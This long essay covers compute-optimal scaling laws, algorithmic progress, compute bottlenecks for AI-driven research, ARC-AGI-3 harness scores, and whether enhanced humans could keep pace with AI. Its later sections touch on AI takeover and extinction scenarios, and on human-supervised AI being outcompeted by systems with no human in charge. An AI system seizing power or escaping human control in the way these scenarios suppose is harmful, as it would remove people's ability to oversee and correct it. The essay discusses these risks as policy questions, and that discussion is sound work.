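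Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a simple formula described the results:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor, because even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. The second term is the extra loss from having too small a model, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

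Their published values for the constants were wrong. The research group Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data and fitted the formula again in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which gave

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658.

For the computing budget that Hoffmann and colleagues used to train their large model, Chinchilla, their published constants imply that the best model would have about 32 billion parameters and be trained on 3 trillion tokens. The corrected constants imply about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, close to the 70 billion and 1.4 trillion that the team chose using other methods.

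Suppose a laboratory has 300 billion tokens of text and keeps making its model ten times larger. The corrected formula predicts these results:

| Parameters | Loss from small size | Loss from limited text | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.357 | 0.132 | 2.306 | 10.0 |
| 10 billion | 0.160 | 0.132 | 2.110 | 8.2 |
| 100 billion | 0.072 | 0.132 | 2.021 | 7.5 |
| 1 trillion | 0.032 | 0.132 | 1.982 | 7.3 |
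| Unlimited | 0 | 0.132 | 1.949 | 7.0 |

The first tenfold increase in model size lowers the loss by 0.197, the second by 0.088 and the third by 0.040. All further growth can lower it by only another 0.032 in total. If the laboratory instead kept the model at 100 billion parameters and trained it on ten times as much text, the loss would fall to 1.946. That would take the same computing power as training the trillion-parameter model on the original text, and the loss would be lower than even an infinitely large model could reach on that text.

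AI companies made nearly this mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised that someone with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the researchers had relied on the early stages of training runs, which biased their advice towards large models trained on too little text. GPT-3 and Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, were each trained on only one or two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that Gopher should have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text. Chinchilla, which they built to test this, scored more than 7 percentage points higher than Gopher on an exam covering 57 subjects.

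A model with a quarter of the parameters of a larger one outperformed it using a similar amount of training compute. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.974 for the smaller model and 2.000 for the larger, which shows that a small difference in loss can accompany a noticeable difference in ability.

The advice to increase size and text together has held up well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes this to the two exponents being nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant. The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it matched the original data well, but when it was fitted to smaller runs, it predicted larger ones less accurately as the gap in computing power widened.

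### How much came from better algorithms?

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly algorithms had improved. They estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as multiplying computing power by 2.8. Even so, they found that growth in computing power had contributed more to the overall improvement than algorithms had.

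Published results differ in many ways at once, so Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the gain by training small models with and without the main innovations of the period. At the quality a modern design reaches with 10^15 operations, all the innovations they tested together cut the computation needed by a factor of only about 7.9. Ho and colleagues' estimate implied a factor of about 22,000 for the whole period.

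Most of the missing gain depended on scale. Around 2012, the leading language models were LSTMs, networks that read a text one token at a time and carry forward a summary of what they have read. Transformers, introduced in 2017, can look back at every earlier token directly. Their advantage over LSTMs is modest in small models but grows with computing power. By extrapolating, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain at the scale of the largest models of 2023.

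Because the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues measured each one's share of the total on a logarithmic scale. The change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72 per cent, or a factor of about 580, leaving a factor of about 12 for everything else. Most of that remainder came from training models on more text for their size, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. So one new architecture and one better way to divide computation between model size and training text produced most of the gains, rather than a steady stream of new ideas.

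If that's right, scaling up the algorithms of 2012 would not have been enough in practice, because matching the best models of 2023 with them would have taken thousands of times more computing power than anyone used. But better algorithms alone wouldn't have been enough either. With the computing power of 2012, the Transformer would have seemed a useful but unremarkable improvement. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a better algorithm would have helped evolution little in a brain the size of a spider's.

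The extrapolation is a weak point, since nobody has trained an LSTM with the resources of a 2023 Transformer. However, the experiments directly show that an algorithm's value can depend on scale, which makes it hard to assign fixed shares of the credit to hardware and software.

### One model with two scores

Two test results from 2026 show how much a model's performance can change after training. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar two-dimensional games without telling it the rules or the goal. People can solve all of the games. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent with the standard setup and 100 per cent with a different one. It was the first model to reach 100 per cent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

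ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the second, called a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the history when it gets long. A chess player under the standard conditions would forget their plan after every move and have to recover it from a notepad.

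| Model | Standard setup | With reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapter adds no parameters and no training, so the improvement comes entirely from how the model uses what it already has. This is close to Engelbart's view that better methods can make the whole system more capable without changing the brain. But the table also supports the opposite view, because GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, still failed most of the test when it could keep its reasoning, while its successors became nearly perfect.

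Thinking for longer helped mainly under the standard conditions. Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score there from 38.6 to 62.7 per cent, but with the adapter it made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that the model scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to none. The extra effort may mostly have gone into working out again what the model had already discovered. (Scores this close to 100 also leave little room for extra thinking to help.)

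Which setup is fairer depends on what the test is for. ARC Prize uses a plain setup because it makes a model's weaknesses easier to see and different companies' models easier to compare. OpenAI objects in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers adapt the software around a model to that model's strengths. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who devised the test, accepted general settings that any customer can use, but not software written specifically for the benchmark.

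We can't tell from these results how much of the improvement between Sol and Astra came from scale. OpenAI doesn't publish the size of either model or the data it trained them on, so outsiders can no longer separate the effects of hardware and software in frontier models, as they could with Gopher and Chinchilla.

Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, about a nine-hundredth as many as Chinchilla, scored 35.69 per cent on the public version of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles. The winning score in the previous year's competition was 24.03 per cent, on a private set. A narrow skill evidently needs much less scale than a general one if the designers choose the method well.

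### Does computing power limit research?

If AI systems do AI research, they might improve the algorithms without needing more hardware. Whether they can depends on how well extra thinking replaces extra experiments. Economists describe this with a *constant-elasticity production function*. Suppose research output *Y* depends equally on computing power *K* and research labour *L*:

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

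The number σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If computing becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to researchers, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ per cent less computing per researcher. Starting with one unit of each input and increasing only labour gives the following output:

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1 million times the labour |
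|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 5.5 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 250,000 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When σ is 0.5, even a million times as many researchers can only double output, because they spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments. When σ is 0, extra researchers achieve nothing until the laboratory buys more computers, which is the strict version of the claim that one input needs the other. Economists call inputs "complements" only when σ is below 1. In a broader sense, inputs are complementary whenever more of one makes the other more valuable, which is true of every row except the first. Two inputs can therefore be complementary in this broader sense without either being a serious bottleneck.

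Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the computing power and wages of leading AI laboratories. When they used total computing power, it and research labour were strong substitutes. But σ fell to about 0 when they adjusted for the computing power needed for experiments on the largest models, which rises every year. That would mean more or better researchers could achieve little without more computers. The data were limited, particularly on wages and on how much computing power went to research.

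The right estimate depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large models. The Transformer's history supports the pessimistic estimate, because its advantage was small at small scale. But Hoffmann and colleagues used runs with at most about 16 billion parameters to work out how to train a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers can also compare designs at several small sizes and see which one improves faster. Such predictions become less accurate when the target model is much larger than the ones tested, so careful researchers can probably avoid many large experiments but not all of them.

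Besides computing power for experiments, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes other possible bottlenecks, namely the computing power needed to train new models and run the AI researchers, and a shortage of human labour if AI can do only part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on the labour shortage and leaves out computing power. It treats research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. Making AI cheaper gets more work done on the tasks it can already do, while making it more capable reduces the number of tasks that only humans can do. If a few essential tasks still need people, greater capability eventually matters more than lower cost.

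### Choosing experiments well

A better researcher may not need to replace experiments if they can make each one more informative. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this ability directly in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing time on one advanced chip.

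They also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. If an expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2. The best model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with an error range of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

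In the production function, this kind of skill multiplies *K* as well as adding to *L*. If σ were 0 and computing power were the bottleneck, hiring more ordinary researchers would not increase output, but researchers who chose experiments 2.3 times as efficiently could multiply output by up to 2.3. Amplification that gave a few people much better judgement might therefore help in a field where many extra workers would not.

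But the models improved much more slowly at surpassing an expert's result than at matching it with less computing. Their performance, measured by the quality of their final solutions, doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration over the period. The problems were also deliberately easy to check and gave quick feedback, while the pessimistic estimate of σ concerns experiments on the largest models, which no single chip can run.

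Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place in TasteVal, but that Gwern found serious problems with the benchmark and that some information may have leaked. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests a different skill, judging which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. It uses 92 pairs for which experienced researchers had stated a preference, and Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with those preferences 77 per cent of the time. TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, whereas TasteVal measures whether experiments work. Being good at finding the next experiment doesn't guarantee good judgement about which problem is worth studying.

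### What carries over to brains?

The scaling law suggests that an enlarged brain would need enough experience to make use of its extra neurons. A child with a larger brain and an ordinary childhood is in some ways like the larger models in the table, which were all trained on the same text and gained less from each increase in size. But the formula also predicts that a model with 100 billion parameters needs only about 74 billion tokens to reach a loss of 2.11, while one with 10 billion parameters needs 300 billion. If brains behave similarly, a larger one could learn the same things from about a quarter of the experience, or learn more from all of it.

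Training matters in both cases, because a large network with random connections contains no knowledge. In 2015, Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens showed how to add units to a trained network without initially changing its behavior, by copying existing connection strengths into the new units. The larger network can then be trained further. A surgeon who added neurons to an adult's cortex could not set their synapses this way, so the new neurons might disrupt what the person already knew.

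But a child usually hears fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while Chinchilla was trained on the equivalent of about a trillion, ten thousand times as many. Children also learn by seeing, touching and acting, and they start with whatever evolution has built in. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has pointed out that a person has about 10^14 synapses but lives for only a few billion seconds. That is tens of thousands of synapses for every second of experience, whereas Chinchilla had 20 training tokens for every parameter. Any scaling rule for brains is unlikely to have the same constants as the formula for language models, and the best balance between size and experience may be completely different.

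We also don't know whether the brain's learning algorithm scales more like a Transformer or an LSTM. Healthy human brains vary so little in size that the two could look much alike over that range.

AI researchers can settle such questions through repeated trials. Hoffmann and colleagues trained hundreds of models and could discard the bad ones. A similar experiment on people would require hundreds of children to grow up, and those for whom it failed would have to live with the result. Companies can also train larger models by adding chips, but a brain has to fit inside a skull, and wiring takes up a larger share of the brain as it grows.

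Copying also means that even a very expensive improvement may be worthwhile, because a company pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has computers for. Many companies train small models on far more text than would be optimal under the scaling law for a fixed training budget, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. People can't copy what they have learned in this way, so each person with an improved brain, and each of their children, would have to learn mathematics from the beginning.

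## Could enhanced humans keep pace with AI?

In the discussion under *SRG 4*, one reader replaced the machine in Good's argument for an intelligence explosion with an "ultraintelligent person". Such a person would produce even more capable people, who would do the same.

Other readers found gaps in this. Someone three SDs above von Neumann still couldn't be an expert in every field, because each takes years to learn, though a team could divide the fields among its members. One reader imagined an ultraintelligent wasp, far better than other wasps at everything wasps do but still unable to build a simple computer, let alone a cleverer wasp. This objection is harder to answer, because the most capable member of a species isn't necessarily able to create a more capable one.

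Whether amplification speeds up or levels off depends on how much each gain helps people find the next one. Suppose the first enhanced generation gains 20 points on some scale of ability. If each later generation gains half as much as the one before, the total approaches but never passes 40 points. If each gains 1.2 times as much, three generations gain 20 + 24 + 28.8, or about 73 points, and the growth keeps accelerating. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but at 25 years per generation, even the accelerating one takes 75 years to reach 73 points.

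### How long does one round take?

Suppose AI companies need six months to produce each new generation of models, implant makers need four years, and embryo selection needs 20 years before the people it produces can help with the next round. To multiply ability by seven in 20 years, each method would need these gains:

| Method | Rounds in 20 years | Gain needed in each round |
|---|---|---|
| AI training | 40 | 5% |
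| Implants | 5 | 48% |
| Embryo selection | 1 | 600% |

The cycle lengths are rough assumptions. Six months may be too long for AI, since OpenAI released both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra in 2026. For implants, Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* (2026) suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes may take several years of research.

A single round of genetic enhancement could produce an unusually large gain, because technicians might one day repeat selection many times in a dish before making a child. Benson-Tilsen adds that they wouldn't have to wait for the children to grow up to learn which variants matter, since billions of living people already provide that information. But unenhanced scientists would have to do all this work. Amplification would begin to accelerate itself only when the enhanced children were old enough to join the research.

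### The calendar

According to *SRG 4*, when Bostrom published his book in 2014, AI experts tended to expect human-level AI around the middle of this century. Its readers disagreed about how much to trust such forecasts. Several public predictions made before 1980 put human-level AI far too early, but most computer scientists in a 1970s survey correctly expected that it would not arrive by 2014.

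A child conceived in early 2027 will turn 20 in late 2047 and will need several more years of training to become a scientist. That child could benefit only from today's embryo selection, which adds perhaps 7 IQ points. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, a 2026 essay by Benson-Tilsen, guessed that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong genetic amplification technically possible within five to ten years. If that work began in 2027, the first strongly enhanced people would turn 20 between about 2053 and 2058. Another commenter guessed that even a gain of 20 or 30 points would take around 50 years, because one lightly modified generation would have to grow up healthy before anyone risked larger changes. The same commenter expected AGI in 5 to 20 years and superintelligence 1 to 10 years after that.

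AI may also make enhanced scientists unnecessary well before it matches people at everything, because it only has to surpass them at research. In November 2026, the start-up Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. In *Import AI 480*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares such results to computers' ability to recognise objects in pictures, which soon stopped seeming remarkable.

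Benson-Tilsen thinks it unreasonable to be very confident that AGI will arrive within 15 years. By AGI he means a system with enough fluid intelligence to improve itself and probably take over the world. He argues that current models do well mainly where they have plenty of human work to learn from, and that they need far more examples than people do. A proof that no human had found is hard to explain as imitation. But mathematics is unusually favourable to AI because a computer can check the answer, so the proof is weaker evidence of what AI can do in fields where good work is hard to tell from bad.

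### Why work on amplification anyway?

In 1993, Vinge expected amplification to be an easier route to superhuman intelligence than AI because it starts from minds that already work. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. His argument has weakened since then, because AI companies trained networks on human writing without having to figure out what a mind is.

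Bostrom thought steady progress in existing technologies would eventually make biological enhancement succeed, while the path to AI was less clear. He still considered it plausible that machines would reach superintelligence first, and expected them to go much further than enhanced humans. *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* summarises his view that enhanced people might become a weak form of superintelligence and speed up work on AI and whole brain emulation. If so, amplification is more likely to hasten machine superintelligence than to replace it.

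Yudkowsky recommends amplification for a different reason. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, think that superhuman AI will kill everyone unless somebody solves alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people want. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies their 2025 book, they argue that the problem is solvable but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from a false one. They compare these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were learning to make gold. Unlike the alchemists' mistakes, a mistake with superintelligence might not be survivable.

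Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own rationalisations and stop expecting ideas to work when they won't. They point out that Einstein discovered general relativity from very little evidence. But he also spent about 30 years on a unified theory of physics that never worked, so extraordinary ability doesn't reliably prevent this kind of mistake, and we can only guess whether still greater ability would.

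Enhanced people might help even if they couldn't solve alignment. *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, also on the If Anyone Builds It website, suggests that they could design better treaties and policies. If they also sped up science and medicine, companies would have less justification for rushing to build superhuman AI.

Benson-Tilsen made a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, posted under the name tsvibt in November 2025. ("HIA" is human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" is the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe.) One argument is a *reversal test*. Few people think making everyone less intelligent would reduce the danger from AI, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it should probably help. He also argues that good outcomes require more understanding than bad ones. Anyone can cut a patient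 open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do next. Greater intelligence should therefore help people trying to make AI safe more than it helps those who would make it dangerous.

Part 2, published in January 2026, replies to the reversal test. Laws and institutions have adapted to people roughly as they are now, so a rapid rise or fall in intelligence could make society worse at controlling dangerous technology. The present level might then be safer than a higher one, at least until institutions caught up.

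### Large gains first, and who is paying

Benson-Tilsen advises against starting with small improvements, even though they should be easier to achieve. He argues that the hardest step is finding out what raises general intelligence, and that anyone who knows this can probably develop the method into a strong one. Many of the weak methods people propose improve only alertness or focus, and taking more of a stimulant eventually makes thinking worse. Small gains are also hard to measure because people get better at intelligence tests with practice.

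He expects the benefits to increase towards the top of the IQ range, so raising someone from 130 to 160 would do much more for the world than raising someone from 100 to 130, though he admits that this needs evidence. The effect on the number of exceptional people is easier to calculate. Suppose a random tenth of the population uses a method that adds half an SD, or 7.5 IQ points. People with an IQ of 160 or more become about seven times as common among the users, and about 1.6 times as common in the whole population. A method that added 45 points would produce the same increase in the whole population if only about one person in 8,000 used it.

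Benson-Tilsen regards embryo selection as the first genuine weak method, and values it partly because the same knowledge could support much stronger selection. If a weak method worked in adults, the researchers trying to develop a strong one could also use it themselves, an advantage this calculation leaves out.

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks, planned to give $2 million to $4 million to projects on human self-enhancement and empowerment. Benson-Tilsen was one of the people recommending grants, though he couldn't approve them alone. Even $4 million is only 2 per cent of the low estimate for developing strong genetic amplification. Merge Labs launched with more than 60 times that amount, but it works on brain interfaces.

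In the FAQ, Benson-Tilsen asks whether a reader would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety or the third working on accelerating amplification. Early progress may well be easy in a neglected field, but people may also neglect a field because they have good reason to think it will produce results too late.

### Would enhanced people speed up AI?

Nothing would stop enhanced people from becoming AI researchers. Part 2 argues that they might speed up the most dangerous research more than the efforts to control it. New theoretical ideas for AI depend on rare insight, and researchers can pursue them with ordinary computers that regulators would struggle to find. Regulation depends more on explaining the danger, negotiating and giving people time to change their minds, which cleverer people can't speed up nearly as much.

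Alignment research may also benefit less from human enhancement than other AI research. Many people can work on improving models at once, each trying thousands of ideas and quickly seeing which ones work. Much alignment work is finding out why approaches fail, and each researcher has to understand the earlier failures before looking for something new. Benson-Tilsen concludes that alignment would gain most from a few extremely able people, while AI development would also gain from many moderately able ones. This is another reason he prefers strong methods.

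He mainly replies that more capable researchers would understand this danger better. Most leaders of AI companies don't want everyone to die, so they would stop if they clearly saw that their work would cause it. AI researchers would also find it harder to ignore warnings from many people who were obviously more capable than they were.

The evidence for this reply is currently poor. One commenter noted that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, but hardly any of them work on reducing the risk from AI. That estimate assumes that the average IQ worldwide is the same as in the countries where the tests were normed, and another reader thought it much too high. But the argument would hold even if the number were only a million. These people's choices suggest that a higher IQ alone won't bring people to Benson-Tilsen's conclusions. They don't prove a lack of judgement, since most of these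 people have other work and some may have considered the danger and dismissed it.

### Values and power

A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* objected that the central problem of alignment also applies to people: keeping a mind's preferences stable while its intelligence grows. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that enhanced people would have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, whereas an AI trained to sound human may have quite different preferences. They propose small, slow increases in intelligence, since enhanced people would only need to be clever enough to design a safe superintelligence, not become one.

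That is a good reason to worry less about people than about unfamiliar machines, but not to trust people completely. Von Neumann, one of Yudkowsky and Soares's models for an enhanced researcher, argued for a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Vinge suggested that a newly built mind might be more benign than an amplified human one, because people evolved to treat competition as deadly.

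Power could also end up with a small group. One of Vinge's informal reviewers told him that individual amplification would create "a rather sinister elite". Benson-Tilsen warns that an early group of enhanced people might form a close community, make the same mistakes and fail to correct one another. Other people might defer to them too readily. He compares raising intelligence without raising wisdom to giving a three-year-old an adult's strength but not the self-control.

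Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the project should choose people who are visibly altruistic and put them in an institution with well-designed incentives. This would concentrate power in whoever does the selecting. Benson-Tilsen prefers to make enhancement available to everyone, because this would also strengthen the majority who want to restrain reckless people. With open access, however, nobody could ensure that the most capable people are kind.

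Even with general access, the benefits would take decades to spread widely, because a genetic method helps only people not yet born. Benson-Tilsen expects some users to be both brilliant and wise by chance, but others would be brilliant without being wise or kind.

### Merging with AI

Merging with AI appears to avoid the choice between improving people and building machines. A person whose brain had a fast enough connection to an AI system might gain whatever abilities the system gained, without the 20-year wait for an enhanced child to grow up.

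Bostrom objects that extra information won't help a brain think much faster unless the parts that make sense of it, which include almost the whole brain, also improve. Replacing those parts would require a prosthetic brain, which would be an artificial general intelligence and wouldn't need to be inside a person. He also cites a study in which Parkinson's patients with deep brain implants did worse than other patients on tests of verbal fluency, attention and memory.

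Suppose a person working without AI needs 100 minutes for a task. Sixty go on work that an AI system could do, 30 on deciding what to aim for and judging the results, and 10 on typing and reading. These are the times with improvements to different parts:

| Arrangement | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Person without AI | 100 |
| With an AI system that does its share instantly | 40 |
| With a perfect brain link as well | 30 |
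| With a keyboard, but a brain that decides twice as fast | 25 |
| AI system able to do every part instantly | 0 |

Once the AI is fast, the person limits how fast the work gets done. In this example, a better brain helps more than a better connection to the AI, but a competitor that doesn't need the person still finishes sooner.

Some readers defended merging as a temporary stage. They said people take in information quickly through their eyes but send it out slowly, so an interface could help most by reading intentions from the brain. A hybrid could also beat a pure machine as long as the human did something the machine couldn't. One reader's example was a competent chess player with a laptop, who could beat both the best humans and much more powerful computers. That was true for a time, but chess programs are now so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes its play worse.

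A person could also stay in the system to decide what it should do, even if this made it slower. In the discussion under SRG 4, one reader objected that most of the superintelligence in such a partnership would come from the AI. Another agreed but said a human master with an AI servant would still be more intelligent than the AI alone, which would be weak in several areas. Even without that advantage, the partnership might be worthwhile because the master's values would guide it. But it couldn't keep pace with systems that had no master, so it would last only if the owners of those systems agreed to keep people in charge, or governments forced them to.

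### What would a pause change?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect amplification to outpace AI. They write that it's "not a plan that can run alongside AI development", because enhanced researchers would need years or decades to work on alignment. They want governments to stop frontier AI development first.

A simple example shows how enhancement and a pause in AI development depend on each other. Suppose ordinary researchers need another 20 years to build superhuman AI and 40 years to learn how to align it. Enhanced researchers who worked twice as fast on both would need 10 and 20 years, so the dangerous AI would still come first, and a decade sooner. With a 15-year pause but no enhancement, superhuman AI would take 35 years and alignment would still take 40. With both, superhuman AI would take 25 years and alignment 20, so alignment would come first. The example ignores the time needed to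 raise the enhanced researchers, which would require a longer pause.

Benson-Tilsen thinks amplification is worth accelerating even without a pause, because AI might take longer than expected. If AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving in each year that it hasn't yet arrived, the chance that it arrives between 40 and 50 years from now is

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 = 0.129 − 0.077 = 0.052.

So if enhanced people could end the danger in 40 years instead of 50, the risk of extinction would fall by about 5 percentage points. If the annual chance were 10 per cent, it would fall by about 1 point. Even 1 point would be very valuable, but the calculation assumes that AGI would kill everyone and that enhanced people would certainly know how to prevent it. If their chance of success were only one in five, the 5-point reduction would shrink to 1 point.

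A pause would make the same ten-year acceleration more valuable. If governments completely prevented AGI for the first 20 years, the reduction in risk would rise from 5 points to 14 on the lower estimate, and from 1 point to 8 on the higher one. A real pause would probably be less complete, because inspectors can find a large data centre by its demand for chips and electricity but can't easily find a few theorists with ordinary computers.

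This is why Benson-Tilsen doesn't think a pause is enough by itself. *New cause area*, his March 2026 appeal for more work on amplification, calls a pause the top priority but argues that people would still need a lasting way out of the danger. Enhanced people might find one by solving alignment, enforcing a longer ban or making AGI seem unnecessary. There is much less reason to wait for a new generation if today's researchers can solve alignment with help from AI.
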